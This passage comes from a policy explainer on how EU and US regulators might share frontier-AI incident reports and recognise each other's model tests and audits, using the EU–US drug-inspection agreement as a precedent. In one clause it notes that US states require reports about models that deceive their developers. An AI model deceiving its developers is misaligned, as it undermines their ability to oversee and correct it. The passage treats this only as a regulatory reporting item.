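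One incident report could usually work too. If Alder's model seriously disrupted a European power grid, Alder would have two days to report it under the Code and 72 hours under New York's rules, so one report within two days would meet both deadlines. If lives were in imminent danger, New York's limit would be 24 hours. A shared form would need extra fields, because the EU also asks about harm to fundamental rights and the American states ask about models that deceive their developers. It would save some work, but each government would still decide separately whether Alder had done enough.

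Mutual recognition goes further, because each government accepts the other's checks in place of its own. It can be slow to set up. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but the arrangement did not begin to work until 2017, after each side had examined how the other's inspectors operated. The American regulator finished recognising all the EU countries in 2019. The agreement does not extend to drug approvals, so a company still needs separate approval to sell its drug in each market.

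Frontier AI regulators would need similar confidence in each other's examiners, legal permission to share trade secrets, and an agreement to warn each other quickly. Each would also want to keep its power to act alone in an emergency. Test results and audit records would be easiest to recognise. Judgements about acceptable risk would be much harder, since the EU counts harms that American law does not, and the July FRONTIER Act would weigh a model's risks against its benefits.

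The EU would also need an American counterpart. CAISI tests models by agreement and doesn't certify that anyone has complied with a law. States can't serve as the counterpart, because the Constitution bars them from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent. The draft Great American AI Act would have required two federal bodies to form coalitions with allied governments on matters including technical standards. Shared test methods would be a sensible place to begin. For now, recognition could only be one-sided. For example, California could change its law to accept a copy of a European incident report, and the AI Office's small evaluation unit could use a CAISI test instead of repeating it.
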